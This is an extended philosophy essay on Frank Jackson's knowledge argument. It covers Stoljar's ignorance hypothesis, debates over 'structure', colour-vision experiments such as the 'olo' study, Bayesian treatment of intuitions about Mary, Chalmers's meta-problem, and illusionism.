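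Ludwig applies Cummins's demand for calibration to surveys, but not to the philosopher's own judgement. He thinks a philosopher can often see the correct answer directly, as we can with the coin. He also denies that disagreement in surveys would show that philosophers are wrong. People from different backgrounds might give different answers to a question in arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that mathematicians don't know the answer. He rejects complete scepticism about thought experiments because they depend on our ability to tell whether one claim follows from another, which every inquiry needs.

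Ludwig compares philosophical training to mathematical training. Philosophers learn to notice ambiguities, try out related cases, listen to criticism and withhold judgement when they are unsure, whereas a survey usually records a quick answer from somebody who has never thought about the subject. This is a good reason not to let survey results override philosophers' judgements about Gettier cases. But mathematicians can check their answers with proofs that others will accept, and it is less clear how a philosopher could find out that a verdict was wrong.

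The comparison helps Jackson's argument even less. Lewis, Conee, Dennett and Jackson all had the training Ludwig describes, yet they disagreed about whether Mary gains anything and, if so, what. Gertler reports that most philosophers reject Jackson's 1982 conclusion, so anyone who defers to experts should hesitate to accept it. Our general ability to tell what follows from what also does not guarantee that we can do so here. We have the whole description of Gettier's case, but in Mary's we have to judge what follows from a complete science that nobody has yet written.

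Ludwig's last objection to surveys would apply even if we knew that the majority was right. He imagines a young Greek philosopher who asks the oracle at Delphi what justice is and gets a true answer. She has good reason to believe it, but she doesn't understand why it is true, and that is what she wanted from philosophy. Similarly, someone who accepts that Mary would learn something because 82.1% of Americans say so still can't explain what completed science would leave out.

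## Can we tell what complete physical knowledge would leave out?

Nobody knows what completed science will contain. Daniel Stoljar, who introduced Experienced Mary, argued in *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006) that this ignorance is enough to defeat the knowledge argument. Mary has learned facts that we haven't, so we can't say what she could deduce from them.

Stoljar's ignorance hypothesis is that we don't know about a type of physical fact that is relevant to consciousness. If he is right, neuroscientists could collect facts of the familiar types forever and still see no connection between brains and the look of red. On his view, we don't know what some of Mary's physical knowledge is about, whereas Dennett thinks we underestimate how much she could work out from it.

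In *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, Stoljar explains how this blocks the zombie argument, and the same reasoning applies to Mary. "All the physical facts" could include the facts of the unknown type or leave them out. If it includes them, we have no good reason to say Mary couldn't work out how red looks. If it leaves them out, she may well learn something, but this shows only that the kinds of physical fact we know about are not the whole truth, which a physicalist can accept.

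Appealing to our ignorance can sound like a way of avoiding the question. Stoljar illustrates the worry with Bill, who announces a theory of some puzzling disease and then says his theory is that he hasn't a clue. Stoljar replies that he doesn't claim to know what explains consciousness. He is addressing a separate question, which is whether any set of physical facts could explain it. The arguments about Mary and zombies are supposed to show that none could, and pointing out our ignorance is a reasonable reply to somebody who claims to have proved that.

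### Slugs on a mosaic

Stoljar illustrates his hypothesis with intelligent slugs who live on a huge mosaic. Every tile is either a triangle or a wedge of a circle. Some wedges fit together to make whole circles, and others form parts of other shapes. The slugs can detect triangles and complete circles, but not wedges.

The slugs find that they can break squares, hexagons and many other shapes into triangles, but not circles. *Ignorance is the answer* (2006), a review of the book on the blog Conscious Entities, describes the resulting schools of thought. Dualist slugs hold that the mosaic has two basic elements, triangles and circles. Others insist that circles must somehow consist of triangles, like everything else, and a radical group says that circles are an illusion. None of them can get it right, because none knows about the slices.

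A slug version of Mary might have learned the position of every triangle before she came across her first circle. The other slugs would correctly say that she couldn't have deduced the circle from what she knew, but they would be wrong to infer that circles are something over and above the tiles.

Conscious Entities objects that the dualist slugs are right that the mosaic has two basic elements, and are mistaken only about what the second one is. This is fair as a point about the story. If the facts we are missing are as different from known physics as slices are from triangles, then dualists were right that known physics leaves something out. They would still be wrong that experience is basic, just as the slugs are wrong about circles. Stoljar does not much mind whether his own view is called materialism. He says it would not count by the standards of the old atomists, but neither would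 the views of Lewis and other well-known materialists.

Jackson's sea slugs also had a science that left things out, and Stoljar counts them among the forerunners of his view. But Jackson used them in 1982 to explain why science has no place for qualia, while Stoljar uses his own slugs to suggest that a better science might have a place for qualia.

### Two earlier mistakes

Stoljar supports his hypothesis with two philosophers who wrongly concluded that physical facts left something out because they didn't know enough. According to the review of *Ignorance and Imagination* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his first example is Descartes, who argued that nothing purely physical could use language intelligently but had no idea of computation in the modern sense. The other is Broad, the inventor of the archangel, who argued that the facts of chemistry must be distinct from those of physics.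 He didn't know the quantum theory of chemical bonding, and once physicists had developed it, the two no longer seemed distinct.

These examples show that an able philosopher can be sure that one set of facts could never explain another, and be wrong. They don't show how often this happens, because Stoljar picked them knowing how they turned out. On the other side, many people were convinced that nobody could use only a ruler and compasses to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, and mathematicians eventually proved them right.

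The reviewer mainly objects that both discoveries concerned what physical things do. Computation explains how a machine can produce sensible answers, and quantum theory explains how atoms hold together. It is hard to see how anyone could learn how red looks from another discovery of this kind. Stoljar replies that people who lack one of two concepts can miss a connection that is obvious to people who have both. Somebody with no concept of pain can understand that John is a number, but only somebody who has that concept can see that if John is a number, he is not in pain. The reviewer answers that in this example, a fact rules an experience out. Physicalists need a case in which physical facts guarantee an experience, and Stoljar's example doesn't help us imagine one.

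Two related views are more specific about what we are missing. Colin McGinn holds that humans are biologically incapable of discovering the relevant facts. Russellian monists hold that the missing facts concern what matter is like in itself, which physics never describes. Stoljar thinks both views might be true but that a physicalist needs neither. He points out that to know a fact is permanently beyond us, we would have to know where the limits of human knowledge are and that the fact lies outside them.

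### McClelland's dilemma

Defenders of the knowledge argument usually reply that we don't need to know what future science will discover, because we already know what *kind* of facts it will describe. McClelland (2019), in *The Knowledge Argument Is Either Indefensible or Redundant*, calls this the claim that the insight behind the argument is "future-proof", meaning that no scientific discovery could overturn it. His dilemma is that defenders either have no good reason to make this claim, which leaves their argument unsupported, or have one, which makes the Mary thought experiment unnecessary.

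A dualist might not mind the second outcome, since physicalism would still be false. But it would defeat Jackson's original strategy, which was to start with a judgment about a story that people accept before they have any theory of what physics can explain. Mary's story couldn't then make up for any weakness in the reason itself.

Torin Alter offers a reason of this kind in *Does the ignorance hypothesis undermine the conceivability and knowledge arguments?* (2009), a direct reply to Stoljar. He argues that whatever scientists discover will be more structure, and that structure alone doesn't determine how anything feels. To illustrate, suppose the slugs somehow knew that every tile in the mosaic, including those they couldn't detect, had straight sides. They could then be sure that no finite number of tiles made a perfect circle, whatever new kinds of tile they discovered. Alter thinks we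 know something like this about physics.

### What "structure" means

In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, Stoljar asks what "structure" would have to mean for this argument to work. The argument needs three claims: that all physical truths are structural, that only structural truths follow from structural truths, and that truths about consciousness are not structural. He considers three definitions of "structure" and argues that none makes all three claims acceptable.

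The simplest definition is that a truth is structural if it is about a relation. But we can work out the shape of a region from facts about how its points are related in space, and a shape is not a relation, so the second claim is false. Some truths about consciousness are also relational, for example that this pain is more intense than that one. Alter answers that such truths are not *solely* about relations, because this one is also about how intense the pains are. Stoljar replies that physical truths are not solely about relations either. When we say that the earth is heavier than the moon, we describe a relation, but we also say something about the physical world.

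Derk Pereboom proposed a better definition. Your brain's shape is an intrinsic property, but it may result entirely from how the brain's parts are arranged. Pereboom counts such properties as structural and contrasts them with *absolutely* intrinsic properties, which don't result from any such arrangement. The argument then requires that how an experience feels is absolutely intrinsic. Stoljar uses the example of feeling as if we are touching velvet. This may be an intrinsic property, but he thinks it is an open question whether it results from relations among parts. He thinks introspection can't settle the question, because we can notice what velvet feels like without noticing whether anything else determines that feeling.

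Pereboom also argues that we can conceive of every truth about arrangement being the same while nobody feels velvet. Stoljar answers that we can really conceive of this only if the feeling is not a matter of arrangement, which is what Pereboom set out to show.

The third definition, which Alter shares with Chalmers, concerns words instead of properties. It counts a truth as structural if a certain limited vocabulary can fully express it. Stoljar's objection concerns the words for space and time that this vocabulary may include. Chalmers has suggested elsewhere that spatial words pick out whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. If so, a description in spatial words implies something about experience, since nothing can cause spatial experiences unless such experiences exist. The third claim would then be false. A defender could drop the spatial words or explain them differently, so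 this objection is more of a problem for Chalmers than for the argument in general.

The objection about velvet seems the strongest, because Stoljar needs only to show that the question is open. Someone who finds it obvious that no arrangement of parts could amount to the feel of velvet is relying on much the same intuition as someone who finds it obvious that Mary would learn something. The structural argument was supposed to support that intuition independently, but here the argument seems to depend on the intuition.

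But if the facts Stoljar thinks we are missing are ordinary scientific ones, like those Descartes and Broad lacked, it is hard to see why they would tell Mary more than the facts we already have. If they are unlike anything in present science, he has moved towards Russellian monism, which Alter accepts. He can rightly reply that the history of science contains surprises nobody could have described in advance, but that gives us no more reason to expect Mary to succeed than to fail.

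### People who lacked colour or gained it

Nobody has complete physical knowledge, but some real people resemble Mary in other ways. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colours, wrote in a personal account of his eyesight that he had thoroughly studied the physics of colour and the physiology of the eye's receptors, but that none of this helped him understand what colours are really like. Jackson would have predicted this, but so would Dennett and Stoljar, since Nordby knew only the science of his time. Nordby also never gained colour vision, so he couldn't find out how far his ideas about colour had been wrong.

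People born blind can learn more about colour than philosophers used to expect. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared adults blind from birth with sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about the colours of invented objects, which none of them could have heard about. So people can learn from conversation why things have the colours they do, as well as which colours they have. Jackson's Mary has all of this knowledge in her room. The study did not test whether anyone could work out how yellow looks, and none of the blind participants later saw it.

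Gene therapy provides a closer parallel to Mary leaving her room. In 2023, Ayelet McKyton and colleagues described four people with a form of achromatopsia, a condition in which the cones, the retinal cells needed for colour vision, don't work. They had seen the world in blurry shades of grey since birth, and knew about colours only from other people and from how light or dark things looked. Doctors treated one eye of each patient with a working copy of the faulty gene. None of the patients reported a dramatic change, but they all said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different. They still showed no colour vision on standard clinical tests, but in specially designed tests they could detect a coloured target with the treated eye and not with the other.

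These patients gained a new kind of experience, but we can't tell whether it resembles what other people have when they see red. Their brains had developed without normal signals from cones, and the treatment may have restored only some of those signals. The researchers also hadn't chosen them for their knowledge of vision, so their reports don't show what an expert could have predicted. The reports do suggest that a real Mary might be disappointed when she first saw a ripe tomato, but that would be evidence about how the brain develops, not about the limits of physics.

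A 2025 experiment by James Fong and colleagues, published in Science Advances, is more like Jackson's story of Fred and his extra colour. People normally have three types of cone, sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. The ranges overlap, so any natural light that stimulates the medium cones also stimulates at least one of the other types. The researchers mapped the individual cones in a small part of each volunteer's retina and aimed tiny pulses of laser light at the medium ones. They called the colour the volunteers saw "olo", after 010, a code meaning that only the medium cones are active.

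Five people saw olo, including three who co-wrote the paper. They described it as a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before, and they had to dilute it with white before even the purest natural blue-green would match. The three co-authors knew in advance which cones the laser would stimulate, and that no natural light could do the same. One of them, Ren Ng, told reporters that they had expected an unprecedented signal but hadn't known what the brain would do with it.

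Ng's remark shows that knowing what happens in the retina is not enough to predict how a colour will look. But the retina is only the first stage of vision, and Mary knows about every stage. Unlike Mary, the volunteers had also seen blue-green all their lives, so they could have imagined a more intense version of it, much as people can imagine an unfamiliar shade of blue. The vision scientist John Barbur denied that olo was a new colour and called it a more saturated green. Experimenters could learn more by asking specialists to describe or match such a colour before they see it. Success would show that people can extend their knowledge from familiar colours to unfamiliar ones, but not that someone who had never seen any colour could work out how one looks.

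Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, compared Mary with language models trained only on text, but tested spelling and sound rather than colour. For example, a model saw 50 sorted examples and had to sort new ones by whether the words rhymed or whether a sentence contained a stray capital letter. Six models averaged between about 45% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, did much better, and Lee and Lim couldn't explain why. All these models are now old. Also, a written description can fully convey whether a sentence contains a stray capital, so failing to notice one is not like being unable to learn from a book how red looks.

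### What would settle the question

The best evidence that physical knowledge leaves nothing out would be a deduction of how red looks from physical facts, with no step that relied on having seen red. If Mary correctly recognised a tomato's colour, that would not show she had found such a deduction, because she might have recognised the colour by its effects on her.

A better test uses Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, who has seen four coloured slides but doesn't know which one matches the sky. Suppose she could pick the right slide by studying the physics and physiology of other people, without scanning her own brain. She might notice that one slide is much lighter than the others, learn that vivid yellow is the lightest of the four colours for most people, and continue until there was only one way to match the slides to the names. Jackson could count this as success, because he now thinks that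 how a colour looks is just its position among the other colours. A dualist would answer that she had matched one set of relations with another, and had needed to see the colours first. To convince both sides, a deduction would have to explain why a state with that position feels like anything at all.

Nobody has deduced what red looks like from physical facts, but this is only weak evidence that no such deduction exists. Nobody has written out every step from fundamental physics to a tulip opening in the morning either, and few people conclude that tulips are not physical. Botanists can describe the kind of steps needed, though, and nobody can yet do this for the look of red.

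A dualist would need to prove that what red looks like can't be deduced from the physical facts. Mathematicians have proved a similar result. For about two thousand years they tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other assumptions, and in the nineteenth century they proved this impossible by describing geometries in which the other assumptions hold and the parallel postulate fails. The corresponding proof about Mary would describe a world in which every physical fact is the same but red looks different or looks like nothing. A zombie world is supposed to be an example. But while mathematicians can check each of Euclid's other assumptions against the new geometries, nobody can check that a zombie world has all the same physical facts, because nobody can write them all down.

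*Artificial consciousness, meta-knowledge, and physical omniscience* argues that the idea of Mary, a person who knows every physical fact but has never seen red, is contradictory because there are "epistemic blindspots", truths that she in particular can't know. For example, "It rained this morning and Mary doesn't know it" may be true, but Mary could never know it. This counts against a Mary who knows everything physical, but it is less clear that it affects Byrne's version, in which she knows only the facts that determine how people see colours.

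McGinn, in *Apropos the Knowledge Argument*, thinks we would be left with "a bare and irreducible dualism" if someone proved that no concepts, including ones we don't yet have, could connect the brain with experience. He knows of no such proof and expects that there isn't one. Defenders of the old-fact view already believe that nobody could deduce how red looks from the physical facts. They would say that such a proof confirmed this without showing that the look of red is non-physical. Jackson couldn't give that answer, because he thinks that if physicalism is true, Mary could deduce how red looks.

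## Would people judge the same about Mary if physicalism were true?

Nobody can yet show that completed science would leave out how red looks, but most people who hear Mary's story think she would learn something when she first saw red. Their reaction is evidence for non-physical facts only if people would be less likely to react that way in a purely physical world. In general, an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A wet street in the morning is usually evidence that it rained overnight, but it is hardly any evidence in a town where a lorry washes the streets at dawn, because the street would be wet anyway.

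### How much a verdict can add

Let H be the hypothesis that there are non-physical facts about experience, and J the observation that somebody judges that Mary would learn something. P(H | J) means the probability of H given J, and ¬H means that H is false. Bayes's theorem, a basic result in probability theory, gives the confidence we should have in H after observing J:

P(H | J) = P(J | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(J | H) × P(H) + P(J | ¬H) × P(¬H)]

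As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out 30% confident that there are non-physical facts. She thinks people are 95% likely to judge that Mary learns something if there are such facts, and 90% likely if there aren't. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence should rise only to about 31% (0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.63)). If she instead thought the judgment was only 30% likely without such facts, her confidence should rise to about 58%. Her own judgment about Mary may feel equally firm in both cases, so she can't work out which figure is right by thinking about Mary again.

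Asking more people may not help much either, because human brains are much alike. If five people reached the verdict independently, the second set of figures would take her confidence above 99%. But suppose that either everyone reaches the verdict or no one does. If physicalism is true, there is a 30% chance that every human brain has a quirk that produces the verdict, and if there are non-physical facts, there is a 95% chance that everyone responds to them. The first person's answer then raises her confidence to 58%, and the next four don't change it. Nor would the answers of every American in the survey about Mary.

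We also need to specify which verdict we are explaining. Lewis, Conee and defenders of the old-fact view all think that Mary would gain something in a purely physical world, so they expect people to say that she does. Jackson wrote in *Mind and Illusion* that the knowledge argument rests on the stronger intuition that nobody could deduce how things look to us from purely physical information. Defenders of the old-fact view expect people to say that too. This intuition is surprising only on views like Dennett's, or Jackson's present one, on which Mary could make the deduction.

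However, physicalists can't make the verdict unsurprising just by adding it to their theory. A detective who revises his story to fit each new clue will never be surprised, but the clues don't support his story. Physicalists need an explanation of the verdict that we would have some reason to believe even without the verdict.

### Why people find consciousness puzzling

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, looks for explanations of this kind. His "hard problem" is to explain why brain processes come with any experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem, and why they say things such as that they can't see how consciousness could be physical. These reactions include what he calls knowledge intuitions, such as the intuition that Mary gains special knowledge when she leaves her room. He knew of no experiments on Mary at the time,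 but predicted that intuitions about cases like hers might be particularly robust.

Talking about consciousness is a kind of behaviour, and scientists know in principle how to explain behaviour, by finding the mechanism that produces it. Chalmers adds that the explanation mustn't mention consciousness. A physicalist and a dualist couldn't both start from the explanation that people say experience is puzzling because they have noticed that it is, though that may be true.

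In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong used a stage trick to explain why experience seems non-physical. A sheet covers a woman's head, and the audience, not seeing her head, seems to see that she has none. Armstrong thought that we similarly don't notice that experience is a process in the brain, so it seems to us not to be one. Chalmers objects that people don't usually make this mistake. When someone's hat blocks our view of another person's head, we don't think that person is headless. Chalmers also has no idea how the processes on his computer work, but they don't seem non-physical to him.

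He finds more promise in a proposal by Derk Pereboom and others that starts with colour. The visual system must track which surfaces are alike, but has little information about their physical properties. An efficient solution is to give each surface a value on a red–green scale, a blue–yellow scale and a brightness scale, and to represent surfaces with the same values as sharing a simple quality. These scales are separate from those for shape and position, so the qualities seem unlike anything physical. Introspection might label our own mental states in the same way. Mary's textbooks could then describe this whole system of labels, but her brain would never have used the label for red. When it did, she would seem to find a quality that the textbooks had left out.

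Chalmers tests such proposals by asking whether they also apply to beliefs. The brain also has to keep track of its beliefs without access to the physical details, but few people are as puzzled by their belief that Paris is the capital of France as by the look of red. Most proposals therefore need to add something that explains the difference. Chalmers suggests that we seem to be directly acquainted with our experiences but not with our beliefs, though physicalists still have to explain why we seem to be. They have parts of an explanation, enough to make the judgement about Mary fairly unsurprising in a physical world, but nobody can justify giving it a probability such as 90%.

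### A program that would claim to have learned something

In 2011 a pseudonymous blogger described an imaginary program that would react much as Mary does. The program, named Martha like Conee's character, is a network of nodes that stand for things such as objects, memories and actions. The nodes affect one another through connections that grow stronger or weaker. Only a small part of the network connects to language, so Martha can report only what happens in that part. Most visual processing happens elsewhere but influences the reportable part.

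Martha also has a learning detector, which switches on whenever the reportable part of the network changes on a large scale. The detector traces the changes back to the new node or connection that started them, and Martha reports that as what she learned. For example, if Martha hears a story in which the villain turns out to be the hero's father, two nodes merge and many others shift in response. The detector finds the merger, and Martha can pass on the important news. Evolution might well favour such a device in a species that depends on language.

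Now suppose that Martha's colour system has never been active. The reportable part already contains the correct colour of every familiar object, the numerical code for each shade, and a good model of the whole network. When colour signals arrive for the first time:

1. The visual part forms a great many new connections.
2. These pull the reportable part into a new arrangement.
3. The learning detector switches on and traces the change to Martha's knowledge of colours.
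4. It looks there for a new reportable connection, such as one between "apple" and "red", but that connection already existed.
5. Martha reports having learned something about colours, but can't say what.

Martha could have predicted all of this from her model of the network, but predicting it wouldn't have prevented it, because modelling a change in the visual part doesn't make the change happen. One reader of the blog thought the signals would also create new reportable nodes for the main colours, which would merge with the existing colour words. Martha would then confidently report having learned what red looks like, which is even closer to what Jackson expected Mary to say.

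This explains what Martha would say, but not why people agree with Jackson about Mary. The blogger suggested that we predict other people's reactions by running some of our own mental machinery on their situation. When we imagine Mary seeing red, that machinery gives us the impression of an indescribable discovery, but we can't tell where the impression came from. This is a guess about psychology, and the blogger didn't claim that human brains work like Martha.

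Anybody can write a program that prints "I have learned something" whenever a camera detects red, and we would learn nothing about Mary from it. Martha is more interesting because its report comes from a part that has another use. The blogger concluded that the knowledge argument can't be logically valid, but Martha only weakens one reason to believe one of its premises. Jackson relied on what Mary would say when she saw red, and Martha would produce much the same report without having missed any physical or non-physical fact.

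Schwarz's design in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* concerns how beliefs change in response to the senses. He thinks consciousness puzzles us because of how our brains process sensory input, and that creatures who processed it the same way would be puzzled even in a purely physical world. According to Chalmers, the brain in this design represents its sensory states inaccurately, but in a way that gives it a fixed starting point for revising its beliefs. Two quite different designs thus lead to similar reports, which gives physicalists some support, though both designers set out to produce such reports.

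### Debunking and illusionism

A debunking explanation is an account of why people hold a belief that does not require the belief to be true. Richard Joyce, for example, has argued that evolution gave us our moral beliefs whether or not they are true, and that they are therefore unjustified. Chalmers sets out the corresponding argument about consciousness:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
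2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore, our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, goes further and concludes that the beliefs are probably false. Illusionism is the view that experiences only seem to have felt qualities. Jackson now says that experience represents tomatoes as having a simple redness that nothing may have, and Frankish says something similar about our awareness of experience itself. He borrows the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's example of an ungainly object that, from exactly one angle, looks like an impossible solid triangle. We need to explain only why the object looks like such a triangle, not how one could exist.

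Frankish has two main arguments. The first is that if we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, we should discount their reports of them. Zombies would talk about their experiences with as much conviction as we do, so he thinks our own claims "afford no evidence" that felt qualities exist. The second is that when a property resists physical explanation or shows up only from one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. Dualists think it counts against physicalism that Mary could learn how red looks only by seeing it, but Frankish thinks it counts at least as much against the existence of any such felt quality.

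Most people find illusionism absurd. In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer thinks illusionists have to explain this too, because we can usually accept that something is an illusion even while we are still subject to it. He examines Pereboom's proposal and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's, that the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, and argues that neither explains why illusionism is so hard to accept. If illusionists could explain it, they could say their theory predicts that it will seem implausible. This would be a fair defence but not an argument for the theory, since people who believe in felt qualities also expect illusionism to seem absurd.

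Physicalists can explain the judgement about Mary without being illusionists. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau recommends ordinary physicalism, on which experiences are real brain states, as a natural way to explain our intuitions. The judgement about Mary should also be easier to explain than the conviction that we have experiences at all, because people have been wrong about what someone could work out, but it is much harder to imagine being wrong about having a headache.

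### The same words without qualia

Epiphenomenalists, who think that qualia have no physical effects, face a special difficulty. If we removed the qualia and left everyone's brain as it is, Jackson would still have written "Epiphenomenal Qualia", and readers would still have said they agreed with it. If these words are 95% likely in a world with such qualia, they are 95% likely in a physically identical world without them. The reader who began at 30% should therefore stay at 30%, however many people agree.

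An epiphenomenalist can reply that a judgement is more than words. Chalmers holds that beliefs about experience partly consist of the experience itself, so a zombie who said the same things would not have the same beliefs. This reply may work for somebody's belief about their own experience while they look at a tomato. It doesn't help anyone who learns about the belief from a book or a survey, because a zombie could have written the same text or ticked the same box.

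Even if what we say about experience is true, that seems to be luck. Adam Pautz's comments on Chalmers, *Consciousness and Coincidence* (2020), focus mainly on this problem and include a new formulation of it. An epiphenomenalist can say that laws of nature connect brain states with the right qualia. But it seems those laws could have been different, so that the brain states that make people scream and complain of pain came with pleasure. People would then make the same complaints, but the complaints would be false. An epiphenomenalist has to explain why we should think the actual laws make them true.

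Dualists like Robinson avoid this problem by holding that non-physical properties affect the brain, so removing them could change what people say. But Chalmers points out that the explanation of what people say might still not depend on consciousness as such. If a non-physical mind affects the brain by carrying out a computation, anything else that carried out the same computation would produce the same words. So our judgement about Mary supports this kind of dualism only if physical mechanisms are less likely to produce that judgement than non-physical ones. Designs like Martha's give us some reason to doubt that they are.

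Russellian monists say that consciousness is part of what physical processes consist of, so what we say about consciousness depends on it. This makes it look less like luck that what we say is true, but it doesn't make our saying it evidence for Russellian monism. If matter with a different inner nature could have had the same structure, people made of it would have said the same things. Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that perhaps only experiences could play the causal roles they play. If so, matter with a different inner nature could not have had the same structure, but we would need a separate reason to believe this before we could use the judgement about Mary as evidence.

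### The experience itself as evidence

Chalmers rejects the debunking argument and defends the reality of experience with a simpler argument: people sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism is true nobody does, so illusionism is false. An illusionist will reply that he expected people to find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious.

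This reply is stronger than it may look. The calculations above treat what people say as the evidence, but we don't learn that we have a headache by hearing ourselves say so. If the evidence is the headache itself, a zombie doesn't have it, whatever the zombie says. Someone with a headache then has evidence that could not exist if there were no felt qualities, which is the strongest support evidence can give one hypothesis over another.

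Frankish answers that any observation can be mistaken, including observations of our own minds. To rule out error, we would need access to our experiences that didn't depend on any causal process, since causal processes can go wrong. But even with such access, the brain would have to represent an experience for us to think or talk about it, and that process can go wrong too, so our thoughts about the experience still wouldn't be certain. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024), who also defends illusionism, describes the usual view of consciousness as having two parts, the experience and the person's knowledge of what it is like. In these terms, Frankish objects that having an experience can't guarantee that the person knows what it is like.

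Even some of Chalmers's allies are unsure how the reply works. In *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), Joseph Levine treats acquaintance as the key to understanding consciousness, but admits that his preferred account of acquaintance doesn't make clear how it could provide data for a theory. Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that those who call it obvious that we have experiences can't support this premise as well as their argument requires. Still, many people will reasonably be more confident that they feel pain than that any theory of introspection is correct, and illusionists ask them to give up their belief that they feel pain because of such a theory.

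The reply gives much less support to the knowledge argument, because most physicalists agree that people feel pain and see red. On their view, a headache is just as certain to exist if physicalism is true. Somebody who looks at a tomato is aware of how red looks, but not that complete physical knowledge would leave this out. That claim is about how the experience relates to an enormous body of science. A person could confirm it by attending closely to the experience only if doing so revealed the experience's whole nature, which most physicalists deny.

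### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Finding out why someone believes something doesn't show that the belief is false. A man who believes his train leaves at noon only because he dreamed it may still be right. Explanations of true beliefs often leave out the thing the belief is about. Chalmers points out that a neuroscientist could explain our beliefs about tables by describing only events in our brains. This gives us no reason to doubt that tables exist, because tables helped to cause those events. So a debunker who explains our beliefs about consciousness without mentioning it must also show that consciousness neither causes those beliefs nor forms any part of the process that produces them.

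This reply works against anyone who thinks that Martha or Pereboom's colour code could refute dualism. In the invented example, the judgement about Mary at worst leaves the reader at 30%. Frankish needs another premise to get from "no evidence" to "probably false", and he relies on the principle that we shouldn't make radical changes to science if modest ones will do. A dualist can also have reasons that don't depend on anyone's reaction to Mary. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help much with the hard problem. But a dualist who accepts a debunking explanation of the judgement about Mary can no longer count that judgement as a reason for dualism.

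### Logic and mathematics

The debunking argument may prove too much. Like Jackson's causal maxim, it threatens arithmetic and logic, and so the reasoning that led us to physicalism. James Tartaglia, an illusionist who rejects physicalism, argues in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that physicalist illusionism leads to widespread scepticism about philosophical reflection and undermines the basis of our physical picture of the world.

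The objection succeeds against the general rule that a belief is unjustified unless what it is about helped to cause it. It also seems to be a problem for the likelihood test. Seven and five couldn't have made eleven, so it seems pointless to ask what people would have believed if they had. The claim that physical facts don't entail how red looks is of the same kind, because no experiment could have changed whether it is true.

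We can still ask whether a method would have given a different answer if the truth had been different, as long as we consider more than one case. Suppose a calculator displays "prime" when we type in a ten-digit number. Whether that number is prime couldn't have been different, but we can try the calculator on other numbers. If it displays "prime" every time, its answer is no evidence that our number is prime, even if it is right. If it gives the right answer for a hundred numbers we have already factored, we should trust it on the next one.

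Our judgement about what Mary could work out changes when we replace red with a triangle or a missing shade of blue. But these are easy cases, because the person already knows lines or neighbouring shades. To test the judgement about red, we would need cases in which someone had no experience of the relevant kind, knew the complete science of it, and then either succeeded or failed in working out how it felt. We have no such cases.
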